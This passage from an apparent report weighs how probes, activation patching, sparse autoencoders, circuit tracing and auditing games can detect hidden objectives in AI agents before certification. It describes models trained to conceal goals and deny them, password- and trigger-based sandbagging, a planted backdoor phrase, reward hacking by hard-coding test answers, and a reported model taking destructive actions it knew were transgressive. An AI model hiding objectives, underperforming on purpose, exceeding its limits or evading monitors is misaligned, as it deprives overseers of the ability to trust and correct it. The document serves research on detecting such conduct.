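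In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used the same device and obtained the strongest results so far. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. In nearly all of them, a reader can identify any lie from the transcript, for example because a database result contradicts what the model tells the user. It was harder to establish whether the probes would also detect lies that no reader could identify this way.

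To test this, the team used models that researchers had trained to have hidden goals. Two of these models denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, a reader could not have told their transcripts apart. The team's best probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the false denials at a 3% false-positive rate. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting.

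This comes closer than anything so far to measuring the telephone company's absence claim, but it doesn't fully measure it. As with the sleeper agent, a goal that arose by accident might be harder to detect. The tester also has to name the goal to ask about it. The definition excludes statements that are true but misleading, which may be all an agent needs to talk a customer out of a refund. The best probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many words at once. Barez and colleagues warn that such a flexible probe may work out an answer from incidental clues instead of finding it in the model.

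Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could catch agents carrying out a secret side task alongside their assigned work. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference is small, and the language models would probably have done better if they had seen the agent's written reasoning. The probes' main advantage here is that they are orders of magnitude cheaper to run. They were also sensitive to the wording of the follow-up question. On the benchmark with longer tasks, general questions about unwanted actions produced false alarms, so the team asked specifically about a hidden side task.

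### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose the telephone company's agent sends 10,000 replies a day, of which 10 are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-positive rate. On an average day the probe catches 9.5 of the 10. It also raises about 100 false alarms among the 9,990 honest replies. Only 9.5 of its 109.4 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. In general, if r is the share of replies that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

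share of alarms that are correct = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The table applies this formula to the results above, assuming that 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. The studies counted different things as positives and negatives, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

| Probe | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, lower end | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
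| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal denials | 94% | 3% | 3.0% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9% |

An alarm that is correct 8.7% of the time is still useful for some purposes. A flagged reply is 87 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random, and a reviewer has to read 109 replies instead of 10,000. If the suspected lie concerns a refund, the reviewer can check it against the bill. But the reviewer often has no independent way to check whether a system has a suspected hidden objective, and the 8.7% figure is then almost the only evidence available.

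The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or 1 in 1,050, for half of the alarms to be correct. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to test roughly 3,150 honest replies without a false alarm. The calculation is the same as for a clean test of disclosures.

Counting alarms instead of investigating them doesn't avoid the problem. The probe would raise 100 alarms a day with no deception and about 109 with 10 deceptive replies. But if the false-positive rate on real calls were 1.1% instead of 1%, an honest agent would trigger 110. The assessor would have to know the false-positive rate for the agent's exact mix of customers to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

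### Activation patching and ablation

Even a correct alarm leaves open whether the information the probe found affects what the agent does. Activation patching tests this by intervention. For the refund question, it might work as follows:

1. Run the agent on an account with an overcharge, and measure how strongly it favours mentioning the refund. Call this measure M.
2. Run it on an almost identical account without the overcharge, and save the activations.
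3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations of one part of the network with the saved ones.
4. Calculate the effect of that part: M in the normal run minus M in the altered run.

In ablation, researchers replace the activations of one part of the network with zeros or with their average value. If the agent then stops mentioning the refund, that part carries information that the agent uses. Anthropic also intervened on internal representations when it suppressed test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, so its experiment could show an effect on behaviour, which a probe could not.

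Researchers can also remove just the information that a probe reads. If the probe's weights are w, they subtract from the activations the component that lies along w:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) × w

Once the information has been removed, the probe can no longer detect it. If the agent's behaviour changes, the information probably mattered, although the operation may have removed something else too. If the behaviour doesn't change, the agent may ignore the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues stress that such redundancy is common, so an intervention that leaves behaviour unchanged is weak evidence that a concept plays no role.

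An intervention can show that part of a network is necessary for a behaviour, if the behaviour disappears without it, or sufficient, if the behaviour survives when researchers disrupt everything else. Researchers need to compare either result with results for random parts of the same size, because damaging almost any large part of a network changes its output. According to Barez and colleagues, the parts researchers identify typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour under study. That may be enough to explain how an agent usually handles refunds, but the unexplained remainder could include an exception for particular customers.

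Patching also requires more access than probing. A developer could give the assessor a file of recorded activations for a probe, but for patching it has to either let the assessor alter the running model or run the assessor's experiments itself.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching both require the assessor to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list what a model represents without the assessor having to choose in advance. Inspecting neurons one at a time works badly for this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the telephone company's agent, one neuron might respond to both overdue bills and Welsh place names.

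A common explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with several concepts sharing a neuron. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains unproven for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in networks with enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, an assessor who finds such a neuron active cannot tell which of its concepts is present.

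A sparse autoencoder converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Each entry in z is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so that training favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then work out what each feature means. In a common automated method, one language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a description. Another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the description is scored on how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

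The method has produced millions of features from large models, but its measured weaknesses are serious for a certifier:

- Training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than 50% of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary substantially, and a feature for a hidden objective would probably be rare.
- In a poorly tuned autoencoder, between 10% and 50% of the features are almost never active and contribute nothing.
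- A general feature can stay silent because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to respond to "short" because another feature already represents that word. A feature for deception could miss particular kinds of deception in the same way.
- Simple probes have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts. Seth and Sankarapu cite further studies in which autoencoders did worse than probes or even random baselines, and one that casts doubt on automatically labelled features for detecting deception.

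Improving an autoencoder's reconstruction does not reliably fix these problems, because the gains often fail to carry over to practical tasks. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods when the concept is known and labelled examples exist, and autoencoders for exploration. An assessor could reasonably use an autoencoder to find a suspicious feature and then test it by intervention. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence, particularly if retraining the autoencoder would have produced a different list of features.

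### Comparing a model before and after training

If the telephone company trained its agent to keep refund totals low, an assessor could narrow the search by comparing the model before and after that training. The assessor would run both versions on the same conversations, then train an autoencoder on the differences between their activations to find features that have appeared or grown stronger. Another design, called a crosscoder, learns a single list of features for both versions and can also compare models of different sizes.

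Researchers have used such comparisons to find features that cause misaligned behaviour. They confirmed the link by intervening on the features that were more active in the later version, because a difference in activity alone does not show that a feature affects behaviour.

False positives are a known problem. Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders that labelled features as new although the earlier model already had them. This was partly due to the penalty that keeps the list sparse. Training can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The comparison may also miss a hidden objective that was already in the model when the telephone company bought it, because both versions will share that objective.

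Models can also be compared cheaply by their behaviour, without inspecting their internals. Kempf and colleagues had a language model read many pairs of replies from two models and describe the differences. According to Barez and colleagues, this method matched one based on autoencoders on many measures and found more differences in overall behaviour, with no access to activations. It would not reveal an objective that affects neither model's replies during the comparison, which is the case where a certifier would want internal evidence.

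### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to show, step by step, how a model gets from an input to an output. For example, it might show that features for "overcharge" and "refund target" combine to suppress the word "refund". Ameisen and colleagues' Circuit Tracer does this with a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps the attention layers, which move information between words, but replaces the other main layers with components similar to sparse autoencoders. The software then calculates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and draws the strongest connections as a diagram.

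The diagram's accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the original model. For a small model with 18 layers, the copy predicted the same next word as the original on only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the copy match exactly on a particular prompt by fixing the attention patterns at their original values and adding a correction for the remaining error at each layer. The diagram then doesn't explain how the model computed its attention patterns or what the corrections contain. Researchers therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis and test it by altering the same features in the original model.

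The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the replacement components for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, took about 3,844 hours of Nvidia H100 time, equivalent to 160 days on one chip. The number of values to train grows with the square of both the depth and the width of the model. Each diagram explains only one word, whereas a conversation in which the agent gradually talks a customer out of a refund has hundreds. Methods for combining diagrams over long outputs are still undeveloped.

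Barez and colleagues warn that if an analysis covers, for example, 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. In practice nobody can calculate the percentage with confidence, so a certifier could not say how much of the model an inspection had left out.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. This text is behavioural evidence, but the model also uses it while working towards an answer, so it has some of the value of internal evidence. If the telephone company's agent writes that it should avoid mentioning the refund because of its target, the assessor learns something the polite reply to the customer would not reveal.

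Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. When OpenAI and Apollo Research changed a model's remarks about being tested, its behaviour changed too. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning says, the reasoning is irrelevant to the answer. Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, other considerations may have influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

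Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models in which linear probes initially detected a signal in the activations that the model was going to refuse a request. The signal dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its reply. A reader of the output could not have observed this drop directly. Methods that translate activations into words, such as Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders, might describe such changes, but Barez and colleagues report that existing methods of this kind often reconstruct the prompt and guess an explanation from it.

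Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good without otherwise changing its behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have repeatedly applied this kind of pressure by accident, and that models are becoming more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning. A clean reasoning record from a newer model may therefore be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same record from an older one. A certifier who compared the two by counting suspicious passages could rank them in the wrong order.

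## Whether inspection finds what testing misses

A certifier inspecting the telephone company's agent for a hidden objective would not know in advance what to look for. Researchers test inspection under this condition with auditing games. One group trains a fault into a language model, and a second group, which knows nothing about the fault, tries to find it. Because the first group knows what the fault is, it can score the second group's findings and measure how much each tool helps.

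### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its replies during training. They planted the objective with documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that several techniques were available, including sparse autoencoders, and that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

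It is harder to say how much of the success came from interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. The teams differed in both tools and data access, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed on its own. The data may also have revealed more than usual, because auditors could search it and find the documents describing the objective. A telephone company that had accidentally rewarded its agent for low refund totals would have no such documents.

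The game also included no sound models, so it could not show how often the auditors would have reported a problem where there was none. The same people could not play again once they knew the answer.

### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners addressed the question of false accusations in a game about sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how a red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed:

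- Cedar, a large model, imitated a much smaller one on many kinds of task unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation.
- Baobab was innocent but used too many double negatives, a habit the red team also gave to Oak.
- Maple was innocent but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
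- Yew was an innocent small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The two teams had already played a trial game with five simpler models that had no distracting habits.

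| Stage | Sandbagging models caught | Innocent models accused | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Final game, without training | 1 of 2 (Oak) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, with training | 1 of 2 (Cedar) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first stage of the final game, the blue team, which had relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to make the mistakes a weaker model makes, so its wrong answers looked innocent. The blue team also found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious because it expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size.

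The probes would have helped with Cedar, whose deception scores were raised on many tasks, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. But the blue team had no reliable way to tell this correct reading from misleading ones. Double negatives also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. The team's one good check on its probes was to instruct a model to underperform and see whether the score rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team rightly ignored it.

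In the second stage, the blue team trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and looked for a jump in its score. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks, and the team changed its verdict on Cedar. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, and its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one correct solution would have raised its score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, including Baobab's by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

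This test requires access to the weights because the auditor has to retrain the model, but the evidence it produces is behavioural. An auditor can therefore benefit from access to the weights without interpreting the model's internals.

With ten models and a single blue team, the two games cannot establish a general detection rate. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors, which can make those detectors unreliable.

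### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game more than 11,000 times. AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations on AI safety. The team planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents about the behaviour. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

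The investigator could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in most tests the investigator also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had | Reads or changes activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
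| User sampling, with automatically generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor gives the model plain text to continue, without the markers that indicate a conversation. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen. A model that has learned to conceal something when it replies as an assistant may still reveal it under these methods. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's activations to use them, but does need more control over the input than the chat box on a company's website would provide.

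Whether internal tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations with the same training against confession. With the stronger training, which explicitly penalised confessions, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with internal tools than with chat alone. In the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

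Interpretability tools looked more useful in some individual cases. In one, the model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it did so in 8. They showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised the number to 14. But prefilling with generated prompts reached 15, so internal access was not essential even in this case.

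Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't find the fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoders showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations while the model writes, often led models to admit to misbehaviour they had not engaged in, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

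The tool may also be at fault. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that researchers had fine-tuned on the activations of one model. This fine-tuning can give an oracle blind spots for specific concepts instead of making it better at uncovering that model's hidden information. A certifier who used such an oracle would have to test it as well as the model.

AuditBench cannot provide a false-alarm rate for certification, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses are not penalised. A run can succeed with nine wrong guesses. If a certifier gave the telephone company ten suspected faults, the company would have to investigate them all, with no assurance that any was real.

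### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Because they know what the fault is, they can check the auditors' answers, which is rarely possible with a natural flaw. If auditors miss the fault, as they did with Cedar, then their methods can miss faults of that kind. If auditors find it, that is weaker evidence that they would find natural flaws, because the way researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find.

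To measure this effect directly, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well tools that inspect model internals worked still varied greatly with the training method, the quirk and the type of model.

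The most realistic method mixed the quirk into one of the original model's training stages instead of adding it at the end, and it often produced quirks that were among the hardest to read. The team also trained 96 fresh models on the output of models with a quirk, and the fresh models were generally much harder still to read. An auditor's success rate on conventional model organisms may therefore overstate how often the auditor would find a flaw that enters gradually during ordinary training.

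Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule. On average, the quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a score for how natural their written reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. The researchers then built models with biases that a medical system might plausibly learn: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses.

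An automated auditor examined 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, it did best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79), which gives a certifier little assurance about models that conceal their reasons.

A certifier cannot correct for unrealistic model organisms with a single adjustment, because the errors run in both directions. A tool that translates activations into words revealed more about racial bias in the models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in the models that had kept more of their conversational quality. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models may be unrealistically hard to catch because they never wrote down a plan to underperform, which a model that came to sandbag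 by accident might do. They also note that a fault tied to a password may be unusually easy to remove with a little training.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unexpected behaviours that models showed in response to real users' prompts, rather than planted faults. They looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one example, the model Gemma had to explain a short function that picks a random number, with two inputs named "max" and "min". It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

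Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the predictor had only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three companies. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings did not change the result. Karvonen was also the lead author of the paper that introduced activation oracles, so the finding does not come from an opponent of the method.

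The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to infer the link from hints, some of which were misleading.

This is the best evidence so far on natural behaviours, but the task was different from searching for hidden objectives. Karvonen and colleagues found each behaviour by reading the model's replies, so none of the behaviours had been missed by behavioural testing. They also excluded activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene might have reproduced the experiment it was supposed to predict. The study gives a certifier good reason to doubt that reading activations will explain a known fault better than reading the transcript, but it does not show whether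 the same tools could reveal a fault that never appears in a transcript.

### Detecting a problem without correcting it

Even when inspection succeeds, the model may go on misbehaving. Konrad and colleagues cite a study by Basu and colleagues of a language model in a clinical setting. The model's answers often failed to address hazards that could be detected in its internal representations, with a gap of 53 percentage points between detection and response.

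Konrad and colleagues use the result to argue that understanding a model's internals should not decide whether an organisation may deploy it. The result also partly supports inspection, which found that the model already contained the relevant medical information. A tester who saw only the missed hazards might conclude that the model lacked this information and recommend more training data. But finding the information does not make the model use it, and Konrad and colleagues cite work in which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning changed models' behaviour more effectively than methods based on sparse autoencoders.

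Suppose a probe on the telephone company's agent detects that a caller is probably not the account holder, but the agent reads out the address anyway. The company could use the probe to block the reply, or it could retrain the agent. Either way, the probe's accuracy would not measure how well the repair worked, so the repaired system would still need its own test.

### Internal evidence in system cards

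Developers already report internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes experiments that used activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and circuit-tracing diagrams as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. For a certifier, the most useful internal result came from the experiment that suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. It gave a reason to trust the behavioural tests somewhat less, though Anthropic still released the model.

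In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic used internal evidence to interpret misconduct that testers had already seen. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes ignorance of the rules a less likely explanation and suggests that clearer rules would not be enough to stop the behaviour. Anthropic used behavioural tests instead to compare the model with others, and judged it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

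Both findings show that something is present in the model, either a representation of being tested or an awareness of wrongdoing, so neither would support the telephone company's claim that its agent has no hidden objective. OpenAI used the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to count how often the model recognised that it was being tested, so that count was behavioural evidence.

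*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on that model are more confident than its methods warrant, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. One concern is that the evaluators are mostly models from the same family as the one they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A similar concern applies to natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic builds from copies of the model under inspection.

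## Whether internal evidence should count, and on what conditions

Inspecting a model's internals has revealed some planted faults and missed others, and nobody has measured how often it finds faults that were not planted. The people who write a certification standard still have to decide whether to require internal evidence, allow it or ignore it. Their decision depends partly on whether the standard is meant to verify a claim about a model or authorise a particular use of it.

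### The risk of settling for behavioural tests

One argument for requiring internal evidence is that developers work towards whatever a standard measures. If certifiers accept tests run without access to the model's internals or training history, passing those tests may come to define safety, and developers will have little reason to pay for anything more. The standard would also be hard to tighten once companies had built their products around it.

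The argument applies mainly to deception. An auditor who examines a finished model may have to outwit a model that is trying to evade detection. A developer who prevents deception from arising during training avoids that problem, so assessing only the finished model may be the harder approach. The alternative is to assess how well the developer understands what its training produced and why, and to require more understanding as models become more capable. Polite transcripts would then not be enough, and the telephone company would have to explain why rewarding low refund totals had not taught its agent to talk customers out of refunds.

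Nobody has a good test of understanding. One candidate is causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, replace the activations everywhere else with activations from other inputs, and check whether the behaviour persists. A developer could pass by stating that every part matters, because the researchers would then have nothing to replace. A usable test would also have to penalise explanations that include more than they need.

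### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu offer some evidence that behavioural standards are already becoming entrenched. They examined 21 laws, codes and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access an independent assessor would need with the access assessors usually get, a difference they call the audit gap. They coded only one of the 21 as needing full white-box access, the California bill SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They attribute the general preference for behavioural evidence to commercial haste, competition between countries and the relative ease of behavioural testing. They expect each new law to copy the last one's evidence requirements, but do not claim to have proved this.

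They also define "fragile assurance". A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what was measured to what is claimed. A fragile claim may still be true. If the telephone company cited 3,000 clean conversations as proof that its agent has no hidden objective, the claim would be fragile even though any laboratory could repeat the test, because an agent that hid its objective could produce the same conversations.

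The size of the gap depends on how one reads the laws. SB-53, the California law that followed the vetoed bill, requires developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It accepts the developers' own tests and documents as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu give it their worst rating because they think such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish properties that behavioural tests cannot verify. They concede that legislators may have deliberately asked for accountable procedures instead of proof. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts. The gap is easier to demonstrate for a certificate, because a certificate states its claim explicitly.

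Defenders of behavioural testing reply that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and drugs fail in comparatively well-understood ways, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. Nobody knows this range of conditions, or operating envelope, for an advanced language model. That is a good reason to doubt that a clean test will predict behaviour everywhere, but it applies to internal evidence too. A probe trained on billing disputes may also fail when the agent meets a kind of conversation the researchers didn't anticipate.

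Seth and Sankarapu list three findings that would make them substantially revise their view:

- Behavioural tests routinely catch hidden objectives before release, without internal evidence.
- Pilot studies show that internal evidence is no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling sound models from cleverly misaligned ones.
- Oversight bodies routinely accept evidence of good procedures as sufficient support for claims that a catastrophic risk is absent.

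The auditing experiments are relevant to the second point because chat-based techniques often matched or outperformed internal tools. They are not conclusive, because researchers planted most of the faults and the pilot studies have not yet been done.

### A theorem about identical test results

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, claim to prove that good predictions can never show that a model works in the right way. Their proof compares a sound model with a compromised one. Let s(x) be the score that the sound model gives an input x, and let v(x) be a feature of the input that equals zero in every case the certifier might test. The compromised model's score is:

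s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Here W is a weight that an attacker or a training accident has added. For the telephone company, v could be 1 when a caller uses a phrase that no test caller uses, and 0 otherwise. When v is 0, the two models give identical answers, so neither accuracy nor any other measure calculated from the test inputs, the right answers and the models' outputs can flag the compromised model more often than the sound one. When a real caller uses the phrase, v becomes 1 and the scores differ by W.

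In a simulation with W set to 8, the two models matched on every test measure, but accuracy in use fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once the feature became active. Shakhovska and colleagues prove in a second theorem that when a feature is nearly inactive during the test, the two models' test results differ slightly, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes less active.

The result is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rests on three assumptions:

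- The certifier tests only inputs on which the feature is inactive. A red team that happened to try the phrase would see the two models behave differently, with no access to their internals. The theorem therefore limits tests that draw on a fixed range of inputs, and does not cover every possible behavioural test.
- The certifier uses only evidence from before release. A monitor that watches real calls may see the phrase in use.
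- The inspector can measure how the model would respond to the inactive feature, and can compare the result with that of a sound model. In a simple linear model, W is visible in the weights even while v is zero. The telephone company has no copy of its agent that it knows to be honest.

The third assumption is a problem for language models. Shakhovska and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages. When a fifth of one class contained the phrase, adding it to other messages fooled the model 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without it. The model's statistical reliability on clean messages hardly changed. The team's internal audit, which measured how much each word influenced the model, also failed to detect the attack, because it too used only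 clean messages, which did not contain the phrase.

The audit did better on a much simpler model that counts short strings of letters. As the attack grew stronger, drift in the pattern of influences rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on the paper's scale, while accuracy misleadingly improved. But the paper's limit for acceptable drift is 0.20, so a certifier who applied it to the average result would have passed a model that the attacker could fool 88% of the time.

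For language models, the theorem gives a reason to want more evidence than test results from familiar inputs, but it does not show that current inspection methods can supply that evidence.

### Licensing experts without understanding them

Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is relevant to deployment, but reject as the "open-box fallacy" the idea that it should decide whether an organisation may use a system. Their main comparison is with surgeons, whom hospitals allow to operate without any theory of how a particular surgeon's brain reaches decisions. Hospitals rely instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

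Their second reason is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A hospital or a telephone company could not tell from a general understanding of the model whether it suited their particular task. Konrad and colleagues therefore want permission to be given for a specific use, with a named organisation in charge, and they set six requirements.

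| Requirement | What the telephone company would need |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | A written scope, such as billing questions, and the share of real conversations that fall within it |
| Verifier strength | A way to check the agent's outputs, such as comparing each stated refund with the bill |
| Monitoring | A statistically valid plan for finding failures after release |
| Accountability | A named party responsible for the agent |
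| Contestability | A way for customers to get reasons and appeal, with records of how long appeals take and how they end |
| Revocation | Stated conditions for withdrawing the agent, and a named person who decides |

The resulting measure, Verification Coverage, gives each requirement a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and a 0 if it is not. The lowest value decides the outcome:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

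If the telephone company met every requirement except revocation, its average would be 0.83 but its coverage would be 0, and it could not deploy the agent. The rule stops a company from making up for a missing appeals process with excellent test scores. If coverage is 1, the authorities can consider the deployment but do not have to approve it.

The rule is stricter than the institutions that inspired it. Konrad and colleagues rate existing arrangements in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each requirement, and all five have at least one low rating. If a low rating counts as 0, none would pass. Medicine's weak point is monitoring, because few approved AI devices come with a prospective study of their performance after release. The measure is also coarse, because it records only whether a monitoring plan exists and is documented.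 A plan that finds half of all disclosures could get the same 1 as one that finds nearly all of them.

The comparison with surgeons also has limits. Examiners know a great deal about how people behave, and a flaw in one surgeon does not imply the same flaw in the next, whereas if the telephone company's agent had a hidden objective, every copy would share it. A hospital can also see many of a surgeon's failures in its patients' results, but a customer whom the agent talks out of a refund may never find out, and so never appeal. This last difference matters even though Konrad and colleagues stress that they are comparing institutions and not minds, because the institutions depend on somebody noticing the harm.

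In response to the objection that only inspection can reveal deceptive objectives, they concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct evidence of such objectives, and that it is necessary wherever no other evidence is reliable. They deny only that it should be required for every deployment. Seth and Sankarapu do not ask for that either, since they accept behavioural evidence for claims about bias and specified robustness.

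The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Under the six requirements, the telephone company might be allowed to use its agent without knowing whether the agent has a hidden objective, provided the company checked refunds independently and could withdraw the agent quickly. The company still could not truthfully certify that the agent has no such objective. A related approach, AI control, limits the damage a model can do whether or not it is misaligned. If a separate program calculated every refund and wrote to the customer, an agent with the refund objective could do much less harm, but the program would provide no evidence of whether the agent had that objective.

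### When an explanation creates false confidence

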